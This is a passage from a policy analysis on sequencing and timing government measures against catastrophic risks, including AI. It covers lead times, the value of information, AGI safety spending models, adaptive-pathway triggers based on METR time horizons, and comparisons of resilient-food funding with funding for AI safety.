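Because the ministry can revise its choices as it learns, it also has to decide which measures to start first and what news should make it change the plan.

### What determines the order

Dividing benefit by cost shows which measures are worth funding, but not which to start first. Officials also need to know each measure's lead time (how long it takes from decision to working safeguard) and which measures depend on others. The testing unit, for example, needs a legal right of access to developers' models. If parliament takes 18 months to pass the law and the ministry takes six months to hire testers, officials should start drafting the law now and start hiring in a year. If they started hiring now, the testers would be in place a year before they had access to the models.

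Lead times matter even for unrelated measures if the same team has to set them up one after another. Suppose measure A takes two years to set up and then averts 0.03 percentage points of risk a year, while B takes six months and averts 0.02 points a year. If the team starts with A, it has to wait two years for A and two and a half for B, and so forgoes 0.03 × 2 + 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.11 points of risk reduction. If it starts with B, it forgoes only 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 2.5 = 0.085 points. B should come first, even though it averts less risk a year than A, because it adds more annual risk reduction for each month the team spends setting it up.

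It also sometimes makes sense to take an opportunity that is about to close before a better one that will stay open. Suppose a treaty conference this year is the only chance to agree common rules on DNA orders, and those rules would reduce risk by 3 points. A research programme would reduce it by 5 points if it began now and 4.5 if it began next year. If officials can manage only one of these a year, starting with the conference reduces risk by 7.5 points in total, compared with 5 if they start with the research and miss the conference.

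Irreversible steps call for more caution than reversible ones. A ministry that buys too many respirators can sell some, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. A government that is unsure about such a release may lose little by postponing it for six months, since it can allow the release later. But irreversibility isn't always a reason to delay, because a catastrophe that happens while officials wait is also irreversible.

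### How much delay is information worth?

Waiting can be worthwhile if officials learn something that changes their choice. Suppose the ministry has to choose between two programmes that cost the same. The safe one averts 2.5 points of risk. The risky one relies on a new technique for controlling AI agents that has an even chance of working. It averts 4 points if the technique works and nothing if it doesn't, which is 2 points in expectation, so the ministry should choose the safe one.

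Now suppose a study could establish for certain whether the technique works. Half the time the ministry would learn that it does and avert 4 points, and half the time it would fall back on the safe programme. The expected result is

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.25 points.

The study therefore adds 0.75 points, a gain that decision analysts call the expected value of perfect information. If waiting loses a share *L* of either programme's benefit, the ministry should wait only when 3.25 × (1 − *L*) is greater than 2.5, so *L* must be below about 23 per cent. If each year of delay loses a tenth of the remaining benefit, a two-year study is worth waiting for because it leaves 2.63 points, but a three-year study is not, because it leaves 2.37, which is less than 2.5.

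Real studies can be wrong, which lowers their value quickly:

| How often the study is right | Expected result without delay | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.25 | 23% |
| 80% of the time | 2.85 | 12% |
| 60% of the time | 2.5 | None |

A study that is right 60 per cent of the time is worthless here. Even after a favourable result, the risky programme would avert only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points in expectation, so the ministry would choose the safe one whatever the study found. The study has value only if it is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

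The ministry can often start the safe programme, run a one-year study alongside it, and switch to the risky programme if the technique works. If starting a year late reduces the risky programme's benefit by a tenth, the expected result is 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.05 points, compared with about 2.9 for doing nothing until the study is finished. This works only if most of the safe programme's money is still unspent or recoverable when the study ends.

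### Paying for research on asteroids and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, adapts the value of information for people who don't want to put a price on a global catastrophe. He asks how much a funder could spend on research before the research and the measure it leads to, taken together, reduced risk no more per dollar than the measure the funder would have chosen anyway. In simplified notation, the answer is the average, over everything the research might find, of

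*C*₁ × (*R*₂ / *R*₁) − *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *R*₁ are the cost and risk reduction of the measure that looks best before the research, and *C*₂ and *R*₂ are those of the measure that looks best afterwards. If research leads a funder from a $100 million measure that averts 1 point to another $100 million measure that averts 1.5, it was worth up to $50 million.

Barrett illustrates the formula with two measures. Governments could spend $7.5 billion to track and deflect asteroids and comets that telescopes can easily see. They could instead spend $1.8 trillion to store a year's food for 7 billion people, which would help after an impact from one of these objects, an impact from a dark comet that telescopes might miss, or a nuclear war.

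| | Tracking and deflection | Food stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion, with nuclear war included | 4 in 100 million | 10 in 100 million |
| Cut in yearly risk per $1 billion, without nuclear war | 4 in 100 million | 0.2 in 100 million |

The better measure therefore depends on whether the analyst includes nuclear war. The value of perfect information does too, at $2 billion with nuclear war and $400 million without it. Barrett's inputs are rough. For example, he puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war between zero and one in a thousand, with one in ten thousand most likely.

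The $400 million is surprisingly high, given that without nuclear war the stockpile has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the more cost-effective measure. This is probably because Barrett assumes budgets are no obstacle, so in that rare case his formula counts a purchase worth $1.8 trillion as a benefit of the research. A ministry that could never afford the stockpile would gain nothing from learning that it was the better buy. Barrett also leaves out the time that research takes, so a funder who has to wait for the results should pay less than he calculates.

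### Should work on AI safety come early or late?

Several researchers have studied timing for AI specifically. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, so someone who works on it early may choose the wrong problem or do work that others would have done anyway.

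Other kinds of work are more valuable early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training that makes people more effective for the rest of their careers. Early recruitment and fundraising can increase how much work people do later. Some research also has to go through many stages in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early. He thought it plausible that doing research on a specific danger immediately rather than later would give less than a tenth of the value, while doing work on growth or direction immediately might give ten times the value. He therefore recommended spending a decade mostly on building up the field and setting its direction, with more research on specific dangers in later decades.

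His advice assumes plenty of time. In the survey he relied on, the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, and 12 of those years have passed. With less time left, growing the field is less valuable. If recruitment makes a field grow by 20 per cent a year, an hour's worth of extra work becomes about six hours after ten years, but only 1.7 hours after three.

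In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives another reason to prepare for an early danger even when a late one is more likely. If human-level AI takes fifty years, many other people will have time to work on making it safe, but if it takes ten, few people besides those already working on it will be able to help. He compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 ("AI soon") with safety work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("AI later").

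His first model assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 100 to 200 years of researchers' time then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra year is worth ten times as much when the total is a tenth of the size. It also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. With median estimates from small groups of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the value of work on AI soon, divided by the value of work on AI later, is

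0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

The 0.22 is the probability that AI comes soon divided by the probability that it comes later. The 1.5 reflects a clearer view of what will be useful if AI comes soon, and the 10 means that the later problem will receive ten times as much work in total.

Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption about growth, that work on each problem attracts more work. A 1 per cent increase in total effort so far therefore keeps the total 1 per cent higher until AI arrives. This adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the value of funding depends on how much the extra 1 per cent costs. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much work, which makes the increase three times as expensive. The ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable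 as work on the earlier one.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that people may be doing too little to prepare for AI arriving soon. But the estimates vary so much that one person's figures can reverse the answer. One researcher's estimate that the later problem would receive only 1.4 times as much work in total would lower the first model's ratio from 3.3 to 0.46.

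If someone now thinks AI is as likely to come before 2035 as in the following 50 years, the 0.22 becomes 1 and the ratios become 15 and 3. Preparing for AI to arrive soon is then the better choice under both models. This calculation still uses the 2015 estimates of effort, so the case for this choice is weaker if most recent safety work has been about AI arriving soon.

### A model of how fast to spend

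A funder also has to decide how much money to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most kinds of work. Each year the funder spends some of the money on safety research and some on influencing AI developers, and invests the rest.

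Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: extra preparation achieves little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The funder chooses the spending that maximises

the sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance of success given preparation by then) × (discount for that year).

The model uses a discount of 2 per cent a year to allow for other disasters that might happen first. It assumes that investments grow by 20 per cent a year at first, with the rate falling towards 8.5 per cent, and that influence loses half its value in under three years if the funder stops paying for it. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress, so in the model it is better to spread money over several years.

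These are approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030. Ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the same case.

| Median year of AGI's arrival | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near, but to save if it is far off. A funder who starts on the flat part of the S-shaped curve gains little from moderate spending. With decades to invest, they can save enough to reach the steep part, but with only a few years left, saving would achieve nothing.

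Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent a year, less than in any cell of the table. The best schedule usually did 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the investment returns. They also tested a "fire alarm", a reliable warning that AGI is about to arrive. If funders learned the date a year ahead and could spend a fifth of their money in that year, the discounted chance of success rose by 56 per cent. The warning also made it better to spend more beforehand, which surprised them.

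The exact percentages deserve little trust. Cook says he thought about some of the model's roughly 40 inputs for only five minutes. The model assumes that spending can't delay AGI, and it handles research by outsiders poorly, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that unspent money keeps growing. Their estimate of the available wealth included $17 billion, more than half the total, from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt a few weeks after they published. The risk of losing savings this way is another reason to spend earlier.

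In some results from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, effort peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. A reader of the EA Forum version objected to this, but it is less strange than it sounds because the model uses a skewed distribution, with AGI more likely to arrive after that year than before it.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, uses the model to calculate what better forecasts would be worth. He compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who went from being almost certain of the wrong forecast to almost certain of the right one would gain about 20 to 40 per cent, depending on which forecast was wrong. Moving from 40 to 60 per cent confidence in one forecast would gain very little, because the best spending schedule would hardly change. An undecided funder should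 therefore expect little benefit from research that only slightly shifts the odds.

In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to tell precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work among themselves. A ministry can apply this to its own budget by funding some measures that would be ready within a year and others that need ten.

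### Planning to change course

Officials can decide in advance what to do when a measure becomes inadequate, even if they can't predict when that will happen. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for this, developed for water management. Planners first define success and list possible actions. For each action, they then work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet the objective, called its adaptation tipping point.

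The date of this point, the action's "sell-by date", depends on how the future unfolds. Planners estimate it by running the action through many scenarios. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. They then join actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the old one is no longer enough, and draw the pathways like a metro map. In one of Haasnoot and colleagues' illustrations, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Planners can then switch to action A or D, which would each last the rest of the century, to B, which would last about five years, or to C, which would last except in one scenario.

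Finally, planners choose signposts (the quantities they will monitor) and triggers (the levels at which they will start a planned action). They immediately carry out only the actions that can't wait or that keep later options open.

Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to much of the Netherlands. They estimated that the existing plan would suffice for about 30 years, and that improvements to the current system would add about ten more. They also found that a decision about floods could remove an option for dealing with drought. As the sea rises, the government could build higher dikes and let the lake rise too, which would store more water for droughts. Or it could use very large pumps to keep the lake at its present level, but then it could no longer store extra water by raising the lake.

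The study shows that planners can draw such a map, but not that the method leads to better results. Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions and call their study a first, tentative test. They also note that, with any planning method, nobody can run a competing plan alongside the real one to see which does better.

Curran, Wreford and Logan (2023) give a simple example of a trigger in *Decision-making in our uncertain world*, a guide for planners in New Zealand. A stretch of coast can't tolerate 0.8 metres of sea-level rise. Defences take time to build, so the council must choose them by the time the sea has risen 0.5 metres, which is the trigger. Choosing takes time too, so the council starts discussing the options at 0.2 metres. If the sea rose by one centimetre a year, the council would have 30 years to build after the trigger. Curran and colleagues say the method works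 best when there is one uncertain condition, it changes in only one direction, and planners can act faster than it changes.

The ministry could draw a pathway for AI testing that might begin with voluntary tests. These would no longer be enough if developers withheld their strongest models, so the ministry would track the share of leading models that developers hand over (the signpost). If that share fell below, say, 90 per cent (the trigger), the ministry would ask parliament for a legal right of access. If the law took 18 months to pass, some dangerous models might go untested in the meantime, so the ministry should draft the bill in advance.

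### Where to put the trigger

Finding the right trigger is harder when the monitored quantity grows exponentially. If a safeguard has a given lead time and the capability has a given doubling time, the ministry must start when the capability reaches

dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

One widely used measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. An online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, reports that METR's old estimate was a doubling every seven months, and that horizons have more recently been growing about tenfold a year. Tenfold growth corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months, or roughly four. The triggers, as fractions of the dangerous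 level, are:

| Lead time of the safeguard | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2.8 | 1/1.8 |
| 18 months | 1/23 | 1/6 |
| 36 months | 1/512 | 1/35 |

If a safeguard takes 18 months, the ministry would therefore have to act when models had reached only about 1/23 of the dangerous level, or 1/32 with the unrounded doubling time of 3.6 months.

Overestimating the doubling time is worse than underestimating it. If the ministry assumes seven months and it is actually four, models will go from the trigger to the dangerous level in about ten months, and the safeguard will be almost eight months late. If the ministry assumes four and it is actually seven, the safeguard will be ready more than a year early, which wastes some money.

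An early trigger is also more likely to be a false alarm, because growth may slow before the capability becomes dangerous. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Officials can waste less on false alarms by splitting the work. Suppose the first 12 of the 18 months go on drafting rules and training a few staff, which is cheap, and the last six on full recruitment, which is expensive. If the capability doubles every four months, the cheap work has to start when it reaches 1/23 of the dangerous level, but the expensive work can wait until it reaches 1/2.8. If the ministry does the cheap work now, it needs only the later trigger.

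### Developers' thresholds as triggers

The capability thresholds that AI companies publish are plans of this kind. The signpost is a test result, the trigger is the threshold, and the action may be tighter security, a delayed release or a pause in training. Jackson and colleagues found that some thresholds are phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without a figure, so nobody can work out how far below the threshold preparations should begin.

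A signpost also has to stay reliable up to the trigger, and METR's time horizon measure no longer does for the strongest models. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already reported in January that the newest models could do all but relatively few of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR must now build much longer ones.

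METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that having too few hard tasks also makes the results depend more on how analysts process them. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, but at a doubling time of four months, 20 per cent is only about five or six weeks of progress. The lack of long tasks is more serious, because above 16 hours the ministry can't tell whether a trigger has been reached.

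For example, the ministry might decide that models become dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If its safeguard takes 18 months and horizons double every seven months, the trigger for starting work is a horizon of 27 hours, which METR can't measure reliably. If horizons double every four months, the trigger is 7 hours, which METR can measure. But a model with a horizon of 16 hours is already past that trigger, and its successors would reach 160 hours in about 13 months, so the ministry would have needed to start about five months earlier.

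Building a better signpost takes time too. If METR needed a year to produce longer tasks and horizons doubled every four months, horizons would grow eightfold in the meantime. To keep pace with growth from today's 16-hour horizon, the new tasks would have to run up to 128 hours.

Delays in reporting also lower the trigger. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, results can come out well after it starts measuring, and it skips some models. By August 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It publishes horizons only for public models, so a developer may already have a stronger unreleased model. If officials see results four months late, the fraction for an 18-month safeguard falls from 1/23 to 1/45.

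The time horizon may also be the wrong quantity to monitor. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a virus. Even in those fields, a model can be reliable at some tasks and fail at others of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore do a dangerous task reliably while its overall time horizon was still below the trigger. The ministry should monitor the particular abilities it fears, and use the time horizon mainly to judge how fast models are improving.

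### Pauses as planned actions

A pause in training appeals to planners because a developer can stop a training run within days, so the trigger can be close to the dangerous level. But the main use of a pause is to give slower safeguards more time, and how much time depends on other developers. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its rivals and pauses alone just before its models become dangerous. A rival will reach the same level six months later. If a safeguard takes 18 months, the ministry would still have to start on it 12 months before the leader reached that level. With capabilities doubling every four months, the trigger would be 1/8 of the dangerous level, compared with 1/23 without the pause.

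A developer may also break a promise to pause. Curran and colleagues say that one weakness of adaptive pathways is that planners cannot make later decision-makers follow the plan. A council has some reason to build a planned sea wall on time, because its own voters would suffer from a delay. But a company that slows down bears the losses itself while everyone shares the benefit, as Mengesha points out. Those losses are greatest when rivals are close, which is also when the company is most tempted to abandon a pause. A government can make the promise more reliable by writing the trigger into law or into a contract with penalties, and by having an outside body monitor the signpost.

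Keeping a promise rigidly can also be a mistake, because a threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Haasnoot and colleagues allow for this by including a full reassessment among the planned responses, for when the assumptions behind a plan clearly no longer hold. A developer could do the same by stating in advance which evidence would justify changing a threshold. Outsiders could then tell whether a change was based on new evidence or made because the pause had become expensive.

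The best time to pause depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in a working paper on when to develop superintelligence, judges the timing by its effects on people's own lives rather than by the value of bringing future generations into existence. By that standard, delay does harm because people die while waiting for the benefits of advanced AI. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

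A late pause also leaves less room for error. If capabilities double every four months, a developer that notices the trigger three months late will have models about 70 per cent more capable than it planned for. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Agreeing when to stop but not when to resume would be one such mistake. A plan should therefore state which safety results would allow training to restart, who would check them, and what happens if nobody has achieved them by a set date.

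## What has been applied to catastrophic risks from advanced AI

The ministry's officials would save a great deal of work if somebody had already carried out all these steps for AI. A study would count as a full prioritisation if it did six things:

1. state an objective;
2. compare several interventions that someone could fund or enact;
3. estimate what each would achieve and cost;
4. allow for overlaps and dependencies between them;
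5. check whether the ranking survives disagreement about models and probabilities;
6. say what should come first.

Searches up to October 2026 found no study of AI measures that does all six. The closest work compares AI safety as a whole with some other use of the money. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared research on making AGI safe with preparing for a collapse of the electricity supply (*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*), and later with preparing to feed people after a nuclear winter (*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, 2022). The table lists these two studies with the other main attempts.

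| Work | Objective | Options | Effects and costs | Interactions | Deep uncertainty | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Lives of present citizens | One package | Itemised costs, one effect for the whole | No | Cautious inputs | No |
| Barrett and Baum | No superintelligence catastrophe | Five kinds of measure | Neither | Yes | Disputed logic marked | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Fewer epidemics | Two safeguards | Joint effect, no costs | Not separated | Many experts | No |
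| Saeri and colleagues | Less severe harm | Unspecified mitigations | Effects only | No | Many experts | No |
| Cook and Corlouer | AGI goes well | Research and influence | Both | Yes | Several scenarios | Yearly schedule |
| Denkenberger and colleagues (foods) | Humanity's long-term potential | Foods or AI safety | Both | No | Two sets of inputs | Foods first |
| Denkenberger and colleagues (industry) | Humanity's long-term potential | Industry preparations or AI safety | Both | No | Two sets of inputs | Preparations first, up to a point |

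Cook and Corlouer handle interactions and timing best, because the funder in their model divides money between research and influence every year. But "research" in the model covers everything from testing to theory, so a ministry can't use it to choose between a testing unit and work on controlling AI agents. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project might have filled several columns if its members had finished the quantitative version. Denkenberger and colleagues did finish their quantitative model, and they identify a best option.

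### How the comparisons model AI safety

Both studies measure success as a share of humanity's long-term potential, meaning all the value that people and their successors could ever achieve. Extinction would lose 100 per cent of it. Like Baum and Barrett's formula, this measure doesn't require anyone to decide what the future is worth.

The part of the foods study that deals with AI works as follows, using the average of each input:

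1. The total existential risk over the next hundred years is 16 per cent, and AI accounts for 26 per cent of that, or about 4.2 per cent. A direct estimate of the AI risk is 8 per cent. Denkenberger and colleagues give the first figure two thirds of the weight, which makes the AI risk about 5.4 per cent.
2. By the time AGI arrives, 500 people will be working on safety. Doubling their work would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes, or 0.006 per cent for each extra researcher.
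3. Returns are logarithmic, so the next researcher achieves about 1.4 times that average, or 0.0084 per cent.
4. Each person who joins now eventually brings the total increase to 2.3 people, which raises the effect to 0.019 per cent.
5. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

On these averages, $100 million would pay for about 17 researchers, who would avert 0.3 per cent of a 5.4 per cent risk, or a little under 0.02 percentage points.

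The model is a Monte Carlo simulation with up to 32,000 draws. For $100 million, the middle 90 per cent of its results run from 0.0002 to 0.1 percentage points. Much of this spread comes from step 2, where the effect of doubling all safety work could be anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. There is little evidence on the size of this effect, which has the same role here as the 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley asked readers to accept.

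The 500 researchers would cost $3 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore asked what one more dollar would achieve after the world had spent $3 billion on AI safety. They considered this cautious because donors had already pledged over $1 billion.

They adapted this part from an unpublished model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which had studied a single organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say it was the only credible public model of how AI safety work affects the far future. It treats all AI safety work as one activity with one price.

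### Food without sunlight

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about six months of food. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the war's survivors would starve if the sun were blocked for five years.

Resilient foods need little or no sunlight. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The money would pay for research, pilot plants and government plans, and large-scale production would begin only after the disaster.

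Denkenberger and colleagues ran the comparison with two sets of inputs. For the first, they drew partly on a survey of 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, of whom eight replied, including two of the study's four authors. Anders Sandberg, another of the authors, supplied the second set himself. These are the averages for nuclear war:

| | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
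| Long-term potential lost if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparations prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

The survey model takes its chance of war from a fault tree for accidental nuclear war, lowered to reflect 47 years without one. Both models also include smaller disasters that cut food production by a tenth. In the survey model, these matter about as much as nuclear war because they are more frequent and respondents thought they would reduce humanity's potential by 13 per cent. Sandberg estimated a reduction of 0.03 per cent, over 400 times smaller.

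The results give the probability that a dollar does more good in foods than in AI safety, and the ratio of the two averages:

| Dollar spent on foods | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | 98%, 400 times as good | 99%, 100 times |
| Average of the whole programme | 92%, 20 times | 97%, 10 times |
| The 100 millionth | 84%, 6 times | 93%, 4 times |

Neglect explains most of the advantage of resilient foods. When returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, which was under $1 million for resilient foods and $3 billion for AI safety. That alone would make a dollar spent on resilient foods 3,000 times as good as one spent on AI safety. Since the survey model makes it only 400 times as good, doubling the work on AI safety must achieve about seven times as much as doubling the work on resilient foods, though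 it costs thousands of times more.

### Life without electricity

The other study is about disasters that could shut down industry across a continent or the world: an extreme solar storm, nuclear weapons detonated high in the atmosphere, a co-ordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic so severe that people stop going to work. Modern farming depends on industrial fertiliser and fuel, and stored food would last only a few months.

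Protecting the world's grids against solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions would cost around $100 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues instead propose setting up ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, all with their own power, for $5 million. This would put 80 per cent of the world's people within a day's journey of instructions on how to make water safe, build stoves and farm tools from scrap, and convert a car so that an animal can pull it. Governments would also need plans for moving people closer to food. The whole programme would cost about $30 million in one model and $50 million in the other.

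The first model relies partly on a poll of the audience at an effective altruism conference in 2018, taken at a presentation on the subject. Sandberg again supplied the second. For a near-total loss of industry, they differ on every important input:

| | Poll model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparations prevent | 40% | 3% |

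Multiplying the figures in each column makes the preparations about 100 times as valuable per year in the poll model. The estimates differ most on how well the preparations would work.

| Dollar spent on preparations | Poll model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | Over 99%, 5,000 times as good as AI safety | 99%, 20 times |
| Average of the whole programme | 95%, 100 times | 76%, 0.2 times |
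| The last one | 88%, 20 times | 50%, 0.05 times |

The last column shows that, with Sandberg's inputs, the last dollar spent on the preparations has an even chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, but does only a twentieth as much good on average. Both can be true because the estimates for AI safety are so spread out. Suppose a dollar for the preparations always achieves 1 unit of good, while a dollar for AI safety has an even chance of achieving 0.1 or 39.9 units. The preparations do more good half the time, but AI safety averages 20 units.

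Denkenberger and colleagues put more trust in the probabilities because the averages depend heavily on a few extreme draws. That is a fair worry, but a funder who wants to do the most good in expectation can't use the probabilities instead, because they don't measure how much better one option is than the other. In Sandberg's model, such a funder would choose AI safety over the complete programme despite a 76 per cent chance that the programme does more good per dollar.

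The ratios can also show how much to spend. People had spent less than $100,000 on these preparations. If the next dollar does 20 times as much good as one for AI safety, as in Sandberg's model, and its value is inversely proportional to total spending, the two are equal once spending reaches about $2 million, which is less than the radios would cost. In the poll model they are equal at about $500 million. Both models therefore support starting the work, but the amounts at which to stop differ by a factor of 250.

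When the study appeared on the EA Forum, a reader objected to its claim of "99%-100% confidence". The team agreed that it should describe such figures as the model's result.

### What the reviewers said

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, asked three experts to assess the foods study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2023). The cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates gave it 40 out of 100, the political scientist Scott Janzwood gave it 65, and Anca Hanea, who specialises in expert judgement, gave it 80.

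Bates thought the study's main structural problem was that it compared resilient foods with AI safety instead of comparing each with doing nothing. He argued that a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and that the method would still rank one above the other if both did harm. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they do report absolute values, and that resilient foods come out roughly 10,000 times as cost-effective as the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. A ratio that large is at least as strong evidence of very optimistic inputs as of a missed opportunity.

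Bates also questioned the study's baseline. If a food shortage made ordinary crops more expensive than mushrooms or bacterial protein, companies could make a fortune selling these alternatives. They might then develop resilient foods without a donor's help, in which case the donor's money would achieve less than the study assumes.

He also found the logarithmic returns odd. The survey asked what roughly $100 million would achieve, as though that sum bought an invention. If so, the first dollar achieves nothing until the rest arrives, and the ratio of 400 is meaningless. The reply was that some early research is cheap and makes later success more likely. That seems right for a literature review or a list of government contacts, but less so for a pilot plant.

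The most damaging exchange concerned cost. Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent some 40 per cent of the harm from a nuclear war. The estimate leaves out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and it assumes distribution still works after the war. Denkenberger and colleagues conceded that the estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the true cost were six times higher, the survey model would imply that the last dollar spent does no more good than a dollar spent on AI safety.

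All the reviewers' doubts about data apply to the industry study too. The survey had only eight responses, and Bates pointed out that Sandberg's model is in effect another survey with one respondent, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence. The team replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs, but accepted that researchers in such a small field may influence one another. Three of the four authors also worked with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which could benefit from the funding they recommend. They disclosed this, and Janzwood considered it hard to avoid because few others would study the subject in such depth.

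Hanea asked whether nuclear war and AI are independent, as the model assumes, and the team agreed that they are not. Armed forces might put AI into nuclear command systems, and a nuclear war might destroy the factories that make AI chips. Including such links would have required another long section.

Another objection was that the paper uses a discount rate of zero. Bates thought this alone would lead most economics journals to reject it, and the team accepted that other rates deserved study. However, a higher rate might not change the ranking. Counting only people alive today, Denkenberger and colleagues put the cost of saving a life at $16 to $12,000 through AI safety, and at $0.20 to $400 through foods for the smaller shortages.

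Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods on the basis of this study. The team replied that they had wanted to attract new money to resilient foods rather than divert money from AI safety.

### Inputs that AI progress has overtaken

Denkenberger and colleagues tested how far their result depends on the inputs. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when they set three inputs in the survey model, or five in Sandberg's, to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. Bates objected that the true values might lie outside those ranges. Another weakness is that they changed only inputs on the foods side. They left the AI side alone because the Oxford project had already examined its uncertainties.

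Several inputs on the AI side now look outdated. The foods study gives current spending on AI safety as $10 million a year, which was already hard to reconcile with the billion dollars in pledges it also mentions. It estimates that there will be 90 to 1,000 safety researchers when AGI arrives, and the field may already be larger. The study also spreads the AI risk over a century.

The 5.4 per cent risk estimate has held up better. It is about half of Ord's 10 per cent, although the study's figure for total existential risk matches his. It also lies between the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts from 2026, which were 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid, though those forecasts concerned the death of a tenth of humanity.

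The timing of AGI also affects the value of resilient foods. They would stop being useful once AGI arrived, because it would either destroy humanity or, the study assumes, provide much better ways to survive a famine. Sandberg's model includes 75 years of use, so if AGI came in ten years, the preparations would lose almost nine tenths of their value.

The table gives a rough calculation of how this affects the ranking. It starts from Sandberg's ratio of 4 for the 100 millionth dollar, and assumes that the value of foods is proportional to the years before AGI and the value of AI safety to the AI risk. A ratio above 1 favours foods.

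| AGI arrives in | AI risk 5% | AI risk 10% | AI risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 years | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 years | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

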